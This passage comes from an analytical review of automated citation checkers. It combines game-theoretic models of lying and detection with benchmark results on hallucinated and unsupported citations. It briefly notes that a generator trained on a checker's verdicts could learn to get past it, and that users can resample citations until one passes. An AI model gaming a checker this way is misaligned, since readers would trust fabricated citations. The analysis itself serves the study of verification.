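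If an answer had to pass both of two calls, the false-pass rate would fall to about 34% and the signal value would rise from 1.9 to 2.7. The signal value would rise further, to 3.7, if the two calls' errors were independent.

Another approach requires a limit on false passes that holds whatever the sender does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out such a requirement for a person who questions a language model over several rounds. The limit has to hold for every false statement, even if the model adapts its answers to the earlier questions. The limit also has to allow for the person's mistakes. If the ideal check has a false-pass limit of *q* and the person carries it out correctly with probability at least *c*, the limit in practice is 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). For *q* = 10% and *c* = 80%, this is 28%.

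Passes that meet this condition can add up as evidence over several rounds without any assumption about the generator's typical errors. But the condition is demanding, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* points out that a good average on a fixed test set does not establish it. It is hard to see how anyone could prove such a limit for a language model that judges support, though it may be feasible for a program that compares a DOI with a database record.

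### A sender who lies more when detection improves

The models so far fix the share of bad statements. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025), the sender can change it. The sender knows whether each statement is good and wants the reader to accept all of them, while the reader wants to accept only the good ones. The sender chooses a policy in advance, such as calling all of the good statements and some of the bad ones good, and the reader knows the policy. A checker exposes some of the false claims and never flags a true one.

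Suppose that 30 of every 100 statements are good and that the reader accepts a statement if it has at least a 50% chance of being good. With no information, the reader would reject everything. The sender can get 60 statements accepted by presenting all 30 good ones as good, along with 30 of the 70 bad ones (43%). Half of the statements presented as good are then good, which just meets the reader's threshold.

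A checker that catches 40% of lies would expose 12 of the 30 lies if the sender changed nothing, and 30 of the remaining 48 claims would be good. But the sender can then lie more, and the best policy is to lie in 50 of the 70 bad cases, or 71%. The checker exposes 20 of these lies and misses 30, so the reader again faces 60 unflagged claims, half of them good.

| Share of lies the checker catches | Bad statements presented as good | Exposed | Missed | Good statements among unflagged claims |
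|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 of 70 | 0 | 30 | 30 of 60 |
| 40%, sender does not adapt | 30 of 70 | 12 | 18 | 30 of 48 |
| 40%, sender adapts | 50 of 70 | 20 | 30 | 30 of 60 |
| 57%, sender adapts | 70 of 70 | 40 | 30 | 30 of 60 |

An unflagged claim has a signal value of 2.33 whenever 30 lies get through, because all of the good statements and 30/70 of the bad ones produce such a claim. The checker becomes more accurate, but its passes don't become any more informative. For a prior probability *μ* and an acceptance threshold *t*, this continues until the detection rate reaches

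1 − *μ*(1 − *t*) / (*t*(1 − *μ*))

which is 57% in this example. At that point the sender is already lying in every bad case and can't compensate any further. If the sender keeps claiming that everything is good and detection rises to 80%, only 14 bad statements get through.

In Min and Ederer's full solution above the threshold, the sender also calls some good statements bad, hoping that the checker will expose the lie and thereby show that the statement is good. At 80% detection, the sender does this in 56% of the good cases, and the reader ends up accepting about 17 bad statements. The reader gains under both this solution and the simpler calculation, but the simpler calculation is probably the better guide because an author is unlikely to disown a sound citation in the hope of being contradicted.

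In this model, the reader still gains nothing from a weak checker that has a small rate of false flags. The false flags make the sender slightly worse off, because some good statements fail.

Vague statements are more damaging. If the sender can also say "this is either good or bad", which is never false, even a perfect checker gives the reader no benefit, because the sender says it about all the good statements and just enough of the bad ones. As a rough equivalent for citations, an author could write that the 1980 letter "examined addiction in patients who received opioids", which a support check should pass, and let the reader draw the wrong conclusion about patients at home. Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021), in *Deceptive Communication*, found that senders in an experiment preferred evasion and partial truth to direct lies.

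Detection also becomes useless if the truth can take three or more values instead of two. Learning that one value is wrong then leaves the reader unsure which of the others is right, and the sender can exploit this uncertainty.

### When weak detection is enough

Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, reaches a much more hopeful result by assuming that the sender and reader partly agree. The truth is a number between 0 and 1. The reader wants to choose an action equal to it, and the sender wants an action higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they prefer. The sender chooses the best message in each case, without committing to a strategy beforehand.

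Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the truth is 0.5, so the sender wants the reader to choose 0.6. If the sender is honest, the reader chooses 0.5 and the sender's loss is 0.01. If the sender claims 0.6 and the reader believes it, the loss is zero. But if the checker exposes the lie, the reader in Balbuzanov's model can assume the worst and choose 0, for a loss of 0.36. Even at a 5% detection rate, the expected loss from lying is 0.018, nearly twice the loss from honesty.

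Balbuzanov derives the exact range of detection rates at which complete honesty is possible for every value of the truth. With a bias of 0.1, the range runs from about 4% to 98%. With a bias of 0.2, it narrows to between 20% and 87%, and above 0.25 no imperfect detection rate is enough. Honesty fails near the top of the range because senders start telling lies that they want the reader to discover. A sender with a high true value can make an absurdly low claim, expecting the reader to detect the lie and take the highest action.

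Vague statements have the opposite effect in Balbuzanov's model from the one they have in Min and Ederer's. If Balbuzanov's sender can name a range instead of a number, complete honesty becomes possible at all high detection rates, because the reader can respond sceptically to ranges that an honest sender would not use.

These results show that honesty can be stable, but they don't guarantee it, because the same game has other equilibria in which the sender reveals much less. Honesty also depends on the reader reacting severely to an exposed lie. A reader who merely ignored the bad citation and kept roughly the same opinion would deter lying much less.

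Dziuda and Salas (2018) studied a sender who always wants the reader to take the highest possible action, so the two sides have no shared interest. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, explain that senders with low true values lie and claim high ones in this model. Those with middling or high values tell the truth, because a checker might catch them lying and the reader would then mistake them for low-value senders. Readers can believe middling claims but must discount very high ones, which may come from low-value liars or truthful high-value senders. Min and Ederer note that detection reduces lying in this model, in contrast to their own, where the sender can commit to a policy.

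Commitment therefore matters a great deal. Min and Ederer also examine cases between the two extremes, and their main result holds if the sender's policy is binding often enough. In one of their examples, where the policy is binding only a third of the time, the reader's payoff rises at first as detection improves, then drops back to its level without a checker, and rises again only when detection is strong. Improving a mediocre checker can thus leave the reader worse off.

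### Tuning a checker against false passes or false flags

Most checkers have a threshold that trades one kind of error for the other. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies how the choice of threshold affects a sender who wants the reader to guess wrong. The table compares three checkers with equal quality by the paper's measure, which is the share of lies they catch minus the share of true messages they flag.

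| False-flag rate | False-pass rate | Signal value of a pass | Signal value of a flag | Messages that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 7 | 1/3 | At least half |
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 1/4 | Half |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 1/7 | At most half |

The last column holds when both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad and the reader doesn't start out nearly certain. Senders settle into mostly telling the truth if the checker prioritises catching lies, and into mostly lying if it prioritises avoiding false flags. In Pawlick and colleagues' numerical examples, the reader does best with a checker whose two error rates are equal, and does equally well with either of the other two. With only two possible answers, a reader who knows that the sender usually lies can believe the opposite of what the sender says.

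A reader of citations can't do this, because a reader who finds that a paper doesn't support a sentence learns little about which paper would, or whether the sentence is true. An increase in honest citing is therefore worth more than the model implies. This favours a checker with few false passes, at least where honest authors can easily get a false flag corrected.

Yang, Yao and Zhou (2025), in *Strategic Disinformation Generation and Detection*, find that better detection initially increases lying, because a message that gets past a better checker is more persuasive. Once the checker catches enough lies, further improvement discourages lying. Catching more lies also means flagging more true messages, so the best design catches an intermediate share of lies. A designer with a better underlying classifier may even choose to catch a smaller share of them.

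### Free writing and costly reading

In all of these models, the checker runs on every message. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, instead models readers with limited attention who choose whether to ignore, trust or verify a paper. An author's reputation is the probability that their paper is correct. Using a correct paper gains the reader *V*, using a wrong one loses *D*, and verifying a paper subtracts *c* from the reader's payoff. Verifying is worthwhile if the author's reputation is between *c*/*V* and 1 − *c*/*D*. Readers ignore papers by authors below this range and trust papers by authors above it.

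With *V* = 1 and *D* = 2, a checking cost of 0.2 means that readers verify authors with reputations between 20% and 90%. As the cost of writing falls, more papers compete for the same attention, so the time each check takes becomes more valuable. If this raises the checking cost to 0.5, readers verify only authors between 50% and 75%. As the cost of writing approaches zero, the range shrinks to a single point at 67%, and the share of papers that anyone verifies falls to zero. Readers then trust everyone above that point without checking and ignore everyone below it, so they ignore an unknown author's citation however good it is.

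Automated checkers could reverse this. In Kuhle's model, readers start checking more papers again if the attention a check requires falls proportionally faster than the cost of writing. In one example, the cost of writing halves, the attention per check falls to a quarter, and readers check everything. Existence checks probably already meet this condition, but slower checks of a paper's evidence may not. Kuhle also assumes that readers check perfectly, which no automated checker does.

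Another response to the shortage of attention is to have an AI system summarise the literature, but errors shared across papers can make the summary wrong. Kuhle assumes that careful papers are independent and each correct with probability *q*, while papers written with the same AI all repeat its answer. A summary that reports the majority view is then reliable only if the share of AI-written papers stays below 1 − 1/(2*q*), which is 37.5% when *q* = 80%. Above that level, the summary is wrong whenever the AI is wrong. A truth check that followed the majority of the papers it retrieved would have the same weakness.

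The limit falls further if an AI reviewer decides which papers enter the literature and favours those that agree with it. If the reviewer accepts half of the papers that disagree, the summary fails once 17% of papers are AI-written. If it accepts fewer than a quarter of those that disagree, the summary repeats the AI's errors even if nobody uses AI to write. Kuhle proposes drawing summaries from preprints that no AI has screened, but this restores the limit to 37.5% at most.

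Sadakane and Tam model a reader who decides after each claim whether to make a costly inspection. The reader would have no reason to inspect if senders never lied, but senders would lie freely if the reader never inspected. In the best equilibrium for the reader, senders therefore still lie sometimes, and the reader inspects high claims at random. The benefit of discovering lies only covers the cost of the inspections, so the reader's entire gain comes from deterring exaggeration.

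They also compare two kinds of inspection, which resemble a support check and a truth check. In their example, a politician says what a climate report found, and the reader can either look in the report to see whether it says so or investigate the climate directly. If both inspections cost the same, the reader does better by checking only whether the claim is a lie. When an inspection reveals the truth, the reader treats an exposed liar the same as an honest person with the same true value, so the liar loses nothing by lying. When the reader learns only that the claim was a lie, the reader can punish the liar with suspicion. This is an argument for keeping support checks even if truth checks become cheap, though it applies only to senders who know that they are misrepresenting a source.

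### How well the assumptions fit citations

A language model is not obviously a strategic sender. A generator with fixed weights does not invent more references because a checker is in use. Its behaviour is closer to the second row of the Min and Ederer table, where a 40% detection rate raises the share of unflagged claims that are good from 50% to 62.5%. The model would adapt only if some process favoured outputs that pass, such as training on the checker's verdicts.

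Strategic behavior can also come from the person using the generator. An author who wants a citation for an unsupported claim can keep requesting new ones until the checker accepts one. If the checker passes 10% of bad citations and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten bad citations passes is 65%. Most authors presumably prefer correct citations, which makes them more like Balbuzanov's partly aligned sender, although wanting to finish the paper quickly is also a form of bias.

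Penalties change the results more than any other assumption. In Min and Ederer's model, an exposed sender loses only the reader's acceptance. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and exposure also brings a penalty of 4, perhaps a retraction or a court sanction. At a detection rate *d*, a lie yields (1 − *d*) − 4*d* on average, which is negative once *d* exceeds 20%. A checker far below the 57% threshold would then stop the lying. But penalties also fall on honest authors. With a false-flag rate of 5%, an author with a good citation would get 0.95 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 on average instead of 1, unless a person reviewed the flags before anyone imposed a penalty.

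A cost of lying may not produce complete honesty. In Kartik (2009), *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the cost of a lie rises with its size. Senders with low true values reveal them through their messages, while those with high values make the same claims, so the reader can't tell them apart. A penalty also has to reach someone who cares about it. A journal can sanction an author who submits a fabricated reference, but not the model that wrote it.

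The models also assume that readers know the checker's error rates and respond sensibly. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a more realistic reader of AI-generated content, who accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, the stakes and remaining effort. This reader considers the stakes much higher in medicine than in casual explanations, and accepts everything if nothing is at stake. The simulation assumes this behaviour rather than providing evidence of it, but it allows for readers who trust a source more than its accuracy justifies.

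Misplaced trust of this kind can make a checker harmful. If the checker in the 100-statement example catches 40% of lies but readers believe it catches 60%, a sender who knows this can present all 70 bad statements as good. Readers expect 28 of them to get through, fewer than the 30 good statements, so they accept every unflagged statement. In fact 42 get through, and readers judge 58 of the 100 statements correctly, compared with 70 if they had no checker.

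## Tests on labelled examples

Researchers measure how often a checker gives false passes and false flags by running it on examples that people have already judged. Checkers do much better on some kinds of error than on others, and the people who judged the examples are sometimes wrong.

### Existence tools

Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five current tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, such as wrong titles, mismatched authors and DOIs that led nowhere. Their counts give the signal value of a pass from each tool:

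| Tool | Bad references caught (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Signal value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 16 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 8.6 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 5.0 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 1.6 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 0.9 |

A pass from one of the first three tools is fairly informative, but a flag is weak evidence. For every tool except HalRef, a flag only about halves the odds that a reference is good, because the tools flag so many good ones. HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so neither its passes nor its flags were useful here.

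The test is small. RefChecker missed one bad reference, and a second miss would have cut the value of its pass from 16 to 8. One document contained 26 of the 33 bad references. HalRef is also built for papers in the format of one family of computational linguistics conferences, so it may do better on those. Still, there are too many false flags to be due to chance. Badalova and Mayr mention gaps in the databases and trouble extracting references from PDFs, and they recommend checking every flag by hand.

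Language models can also judge references from memory, without a database. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 12 models this way on 1,119 computer science references, about half of them bad. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the bad references and flagged 15% of the good ones, so a good reference was about 9 times as likely to pass as a bad one. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 5% of the good references but caught fewer than half of the bad ones, so a good reference was only 1.8 times as likely to pass. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught as many bad references as Claude but flagged 70% of the good ones. For most models, the hardest errors to catch were swapped author lists and titles with one or two altered words.

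Checking references from memory is unreliable for recent papers. GPT-5.1's false-flag rate rose from 41% to 76% on references to work from 2024 and 2025, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as invented.

Access to databases helped less than one might expect. With up to five searches per reference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 99% of the bad references but also flagged 43% of the good ones, more than three times its earlier rate. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Kim and colleagues got much better results by letting a rule-based program settle the clear cases and sending only the uncertain ones to a model. This caught 99% of bad references and flagged 3.7% of good ones, so a good reference was almost 100 times as likely to pass as a bad one. However, they developed the program alongside the test and regard the result as an upper bound.

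Even that combination would produce mostly false flags in ordinary use. If 2% of references were bad, about a third of its flags would be correct, compared with 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These figures are also less stable than they look. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of good references in May 2026 and 15% in September, on the same test. Rewording the prompt changed some models' false-flag rates by as much as 37 percentage points, though it barely changed their ranking. The ranking did change when a real paper cited with the wrong venue or authors wasn't counted as a bad reference. Under that definition, the rule-based program alone does better than the combination.

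### References that nobody can resolve

Many existence tools have a third verdict for references they can neither confirm nor reject. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, found that it can be the most common one. They asked four models without search tools to write academic paragraphs with references, and collected 17,443 citations. A program then looked for the closest record in Crossref and Semantic Scholar and scored the match:

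score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each component runs from 0 to 1. The program labels a reference "existing" with a score of 0.85 or above, "fabricated" below 0.60 and "unresolved" in between. A reference with a real title, year and venue but entirely invented authors scores 0.80, so it is unresolved.

Depending on the model and the prompt, 36% to 61% of the citations were unresolved. To find out what these were, Zhao and colleagues looked up a sample of 100 citations by hand:

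| Program's label | Real | Fabricated | People couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 16 | 15 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 29 | 2 |

A pass was very reliable in this sample, but the unresolved references in the middle row are harder to handle. Accepting them would miss 16 of the 45 references that people identified as fabricated, while rejecting them would mean accusing some honest authors. The share of honest authors would be larger in practice, because most references in a submitted paper are real. In this sample, models wrote the references from memory, and no more than 48% of the citations in any condition passed.

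### Early results on support checks

Support checks are harder to test because people first have to agree on what counts as support. In 2023, Yue and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged support correctly about 85% of the time on answers from Microsoft's AI search engine. They cautioned against giving this result too much weight because GPT-4 had also written the answers.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combines seven datasets with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. It scores checkers by macro-F1, the average of separate F1 scores for the two labels. The best models, including a version of GPT-3.5 that the researchers trained for the task, reached only about 80%.

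The average covers large differences between subjects. On questions written by experts in their own fields, GPT-4 passed 66% of unsupported claims and rejected 16% of supported ones when it answered without reasoning first. Supported claims were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely to pass as unsupported ones (84% against 66%), which is hardly better than no check. When GPT-4 reasoned first on short factual questions, they were about 4 times as likely to pass.

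Li and colleagues also examined more than 300 errors by GPT-3.5. In about two-thirds of them, the model had missed a detail or failed to draw a simple inference. Another 27% arose because the annotators had seen the whole web page, while the model saw only an extract. The model may have judged some of these correctly on the evidence it had.

The best-known comparison today is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets with a public ranking. The ranking uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good claims a checker passes and the share of bad claims it rejects. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* reported that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger version of MiniCheck, led its early results. By November 2026, according to *GauntletScore* (2026), the top five were Type-Safe's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, Liquid AI's d1-ultra and Bespoke Labs' Nimble.

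*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 78.6% for Jev on the collection's 29,320 examples. At that accuracy, a good claim is about 2.5 times as likely to pass as a bad one if the checker rejects only 5% of good claims, but about 12 times as likely if it passes only 5% of bad ones.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A checker can also lose points for a correct answer if the example is labelled wrongly. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for labelling mistakes in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They ran four language models on the examples and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Other model calls then discarded the cases with poor reasoning, and the researchers inspected the remaining 344 themselves.

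The inspectors concluded that 117 labels (6.7% of the set) were wrong and another 159 examples (9.1%) were ambiguous. The models had clearly made a mistake in only 68 of the 344 cases. Even the inspectors found the work difficult. In the first round, pairs of them agreed on just 52% of the examples.

Some of the ambiguity came from missing context or vague wording. In other cases, the answer depended on how much outside knowledge to allow. One claim follows from its source only if the reader knows that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. Other cases depended on rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 supports a claim of 1,000.

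Cleaning the data changed the ranking of the nine checkers. MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version fell from second to fifth, although its macro-F1 score rose from 73 to 81. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second as its score rose from 73 to 85. Most of the corrected labels changed from unsupported to supported, so checkers had been right to pass some of the claims originally labelled unsupported.

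Seo and colleagues inspected only examples where a model disagreed with the label, so every correction biased the labels toward at least one model's answer. They would have missed any mistake that an annotator and all four models shared. The true share of wrong labels is therefore probably higher than they found, and the cleaned scores may somewhat overstate how well language models perform.

Labelling errors distort test results most when the checker is good. Suppose a checker passes 95% of good citations and 1% of bad ones, so a good citation is 95 times as likely to pass as a bad one. If 5% of the examples labelled bad are really good, the checker will correctly pass nearly all of those, and its measured false-pass rate will be about 5.7%. Good citations will then appear only about 17 times as likely to pass as bad ones. A test with this many labelling errors can't distinguish an excellent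 checker from a decent one.

### Similar scores, different errors

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, show how much a single score can hide. They generated a long report on 25 subjects, from beekeeping to black holes, and deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of its cited claims. For example, they changed one claim to state that a Taylor series is a finite sum, although the cited calculus textbook defines it as infinite. Eight models then judged 624 pairs of claims and citations on whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the facts, for 1,248 decisions in all.

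On factual support, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. But GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the good citations, while GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The published scores also imply how many bad citations each one passed:

| Model | F1 | Good citations rejected | Bad citations passed | Signal value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 18% | about 14% | about 6 |
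| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.65 | 47% | about 2% | about 22 |

GPT-OSS-120B would be the better checker for a reader who sees only what passes, but it would frustrate authors because it rejects almost half of the good citations.

Most of the models were too strict. On average, they rejected at least 86% of the altered claims, even for the subtlest kinds of alteration, and nearly all of the claims that had been turned into their opposites. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest but had no statistically reliable advantage on factual support.

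The answer key for this test came partly from language models. Six models voted on each decision, and a person then reviewed all the votes and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed. Two of the six were also among the eight models tested. If all six models made the same error, the reviewer may overlook it, and the test would then count that error as correct. The test also uses only one report, so the results may not apply to other kinds of writing.

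### Partial support and combined sources

Many mistakes occur when a source supports only part of a claim, or when support requires several sources. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) built CAQA, a large test of such cases, in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* They started with a database of linked facts and a question whose answer requires some of those facts, then used ChatGPT to turn the facts into a cited passage. They left out a necessary fact to create partial support, and replaced the answer to create a contradiction.

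In one example, the answer is that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*. The cited passage confirms that Ledger is in the film but doesn't give his role. A model that remembers the film could easily miss this and accept the citation.

All 25 checkers in the study were poor at recognising partial support. They also did worse when they had to combine facts. GPT models had more trouble with chains of facts and overlapping facts, while other models had more trouble with independent facts from several sources. Training on CAQA raised most models above 90% on every category. Part of this gain may come from learning how the artificial examples look, but the trained models also did better than existing specialised checkers on a separate dataset.

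The same kinds of case are difficult for generators. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces CiteControl, which tests whether a model cites all the documents needed to establish its answer. The researchers already know which documents those are, so the test doesn't use a checker. Buchmann and Gurevych considered automated checkers too unreliable, citing Hu and colleagues' finding that accuracy can fall to about 50% in complex cases.

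For example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another gives the date of a coup there. A model that cites only the second has the right answer but incomplete evidence. When one document was enough, all but the smallest of the 18 models cited it almost every time. When the answer required a chain of two to four documents, even the best model, GPT-5.2, found only 87% of the necessary evidence for the questions it answered correctly. Generators are therefore most likely to cite incomplete evidence when an answer depends on several documents, which is also when checkers are least likely to notice.

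Checkers can also rate a fully supported claim as only partly supported. *Peerify* (2026) took claims directly from papers, so every claim had support, and examined 150 of the errors that five checkers made. In one common type of error, the checker found the right passage but downgraded the claim because the passage didn't repeat some detail, such as an exact count. In another, the search didn't find the passage.

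There is also no agreement on how serious partial support is. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses a six-level scale that treats partial support as a minor error, including claims that generalise too far or go beyond the scope of the source. Citing the 1980 letter on addiction as evidence about patients at home might well count as minor on this scale, although this kind of stretching made the letter so harmful.

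### The right case and the wrong page

*Is this Citation on Point?*, by Apurv Verma, shows most clearly how support checks perform as errors become subtler. Verma tested 14 configurations of language models on citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Each configuration received a paragraph with one citation marked and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. The task was to determine whether the source supported the statement.

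Verma created bad citations in three ways. The easiest to detect replaces the case with one from an unrelated document. The next replaces it with another case cited earlier in the same document, which is likely to concern similar law. The hardest keeps the case and changes only the page number. These are the results for court opinions, with the last column showing what a pass is worth when the possible error is a wrong page:

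| Model | Unrelated case caught | Nearby case caught | Wrong page caught | Good citations flagged | Signal value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 73.6% | 38.4% | 11.2% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.8% | 76.3% | 42.0% | 20.0% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9% | 84.8% | 59.5% | 43.7% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 2.0 |
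| GPT-5-mini | 96.2% | 74.6% | 43.6% | 9.8% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 (reasoning) | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.2% | 88.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9% | 83.2% | 59.2% | 11.9% | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 84.4% | 58.3% | 11.9% | 2.1 |
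| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 2.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 catches easy errors far more reliably than hard ones. It passes 95.9% of good citations but only 0.8% of citations to unrelated cases, so a good citation is about 120 times as likely to pass as one to an unrelated case. It also passes 63.5% of citations to the wrong page, so a good citation is only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as one of those. If a reader initially thinks a citation is as likely to be bad as good, a pass should make them 99% confident that it is good when the only possible error is an unrelated case, 84% when it is a nearby case, and 60% when it is a wrong page.

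The 120 is rough because it depends on a handful of missed errors. The 1.5 is also approximate, because Verma reports a single false-flag rate for all good citations, and the rate for those with a page number may be different.

Models did better on briefs, catching 52% to 83% of wrong pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best result on briefs, with a pass worth about 5. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, so that a wrong page stands out more, but didn't test this. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason at length improved its results on both kinds of document. Newer and larger models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than the older Claude Sonnet 4, partly because it flagged so little.

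Three legal analysts checked whether the altered citations were bad. Each judged 23 citations from each dataset, and their answers matched the intended labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. The sample was small, and individual analysts' agreement with the labels ranged from 70% to 96%. Some altered citations probably do support their statements by chance, which would make the models look worse than they are, but such cases can't explain most of the misses. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a paragraph that quoted the case, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. In about two-thirds of all its misses on wrong pages, GPT-5 reported an explicit statement that wasn't on the page.

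Verma then tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for any quoted words and to judge only the cited page. The models caught more wrong pages but also flagged more good citations, and Verma concludes that the prompt made them more sceptical but no more selective. This seems a little harsh, because on court opinions the stricter prompt increased the value of a pass for all 14 configurations, to between 1.7 and 3.0. However, a flag became less informative for nearly all of them.

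A wrong page number is often less serious than the results make it look. The passage that supports the statement is usually in the cited case, a few pages away, and a lawyer who looked for it would probably find it. The test is valuable mainly because it shows whether a model compares the statement with the text it is given.

It may also explain why these models did so much worse than those in the study by Leung and colleagues, which caught most alterations. A model can reject the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum without reading the textbook, because the claim is false. In the legal test, the statement is usually correct and only the cited page is wrong, so a model that relies on what it remembers about the law will tend to pass the citation. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that tests with false claims overstate how well a checker reads its sources.

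### Artificial and natural errors

Most of these studies rely on errors that researchers introduced on purpose. This makes the correct answers easy to obtain and lets researchers change one thing at a time. Verma needed planted errors to show that the same model catches 99% of one kind of error and 37% of another. But planted errors can't show how often each kind occurs in real writing, and the value of a pass depends heavily on those frequencies.

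Suppose that 90% of the bad citations a reader meets are to unrelated cases and 10% are to the wrong page. Claude Opus 4.6 would pass 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 63.5%, or about 7%, of them. A pass would then multiply the odds that a citation is good by about 14, instead of by 120 when all the bad citations are to unrelated cases. If the two errors were equally common, a pass would multiply the odds by 3.

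Artificial errors may also differ in kind from natural ones. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) had a model introduce increasingly serious mistakes into correct answers, and asked a human expert to do the same. Two evaluators compared the results without knowing which were which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. The model can therefore imitate an expert who is inventing errors, but this is little evidence about the errors that people and generators make by accident.

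Natural errors are much harder to label than artificial ones. *AtomCite* (2026) tests a tool that checks citations to individual pages of long documents, using both kinds of error. In a sample, the tool's automatic labels disagreed with human judgments on 7% of the artificial errors, but on 37% of one group of natural examples and 65% of another. A simple checker that read only the extracted text appeared better than one that looked at the page when scored against the automatic labels, but worse when scored against the human labels, because it had been flagging almost half of the good claims.

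AtomCite caught 97% to 99% of the natural errors, measured against the human labels. This is encouraging, although the researchers were testing their own tool. All the errors it missed were cases of partial support, where CAQA also found checkers weakest.

Some of the legal study's smaller experiments use errors closer to those a person might make. Verma replaced the original case with one that it distinguishes (explains why the other case doesn't apply) or criticises (questions the other case's reasoning). The substitute is about the same law but doesn't support the statement. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 91% of the distinguished cases and 81% of the criticised ones, and flagged none of the good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 74% and 68%. Each group had fewer than 40 examples, so these figures are only a rough guide.

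The legal study tested no models newer than GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer ones may do better. Giving models more tools may not be enough alone. Verma cites a 2026 legal benchmark by Liu and colleagues in which agentic checkers were still weakest on wrong page numbers and misrepresented content.

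## Experiments on errors shared by checkers and generators

A test on labelled examples shows how often one checker fails, but researchers have to compare mistakes item by item to find out whether a second checker would have caught what the first one missed, or whether a checker is especially likely to miss the mistakes of the generator it is checking.

Checkers can make the same errors as each other or as the generator, and a checker and a generator can both rely on a source that is wrong. These problems need different remedies. A checker from another company might avoid some of the generator's mistakes, but it will repeat a mistake in a source they both use.

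### Checkers that fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so 60% of the time. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those with different makers and designs. Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, since a good multiple-choice question has a tempting wrong answer that would attract people too.

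There are far more ways to get a reference wrong than a multiple-choice question. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, checked 69,557 references written by ten models against three databases. When three or more models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. This is partly because models often cite the same well-known papers, which are real. Still, the figure suggests that models mostly invent different papers, so shared errors are a much smaller problem when checking whether a reference exists than the multiple-choice results would imply.

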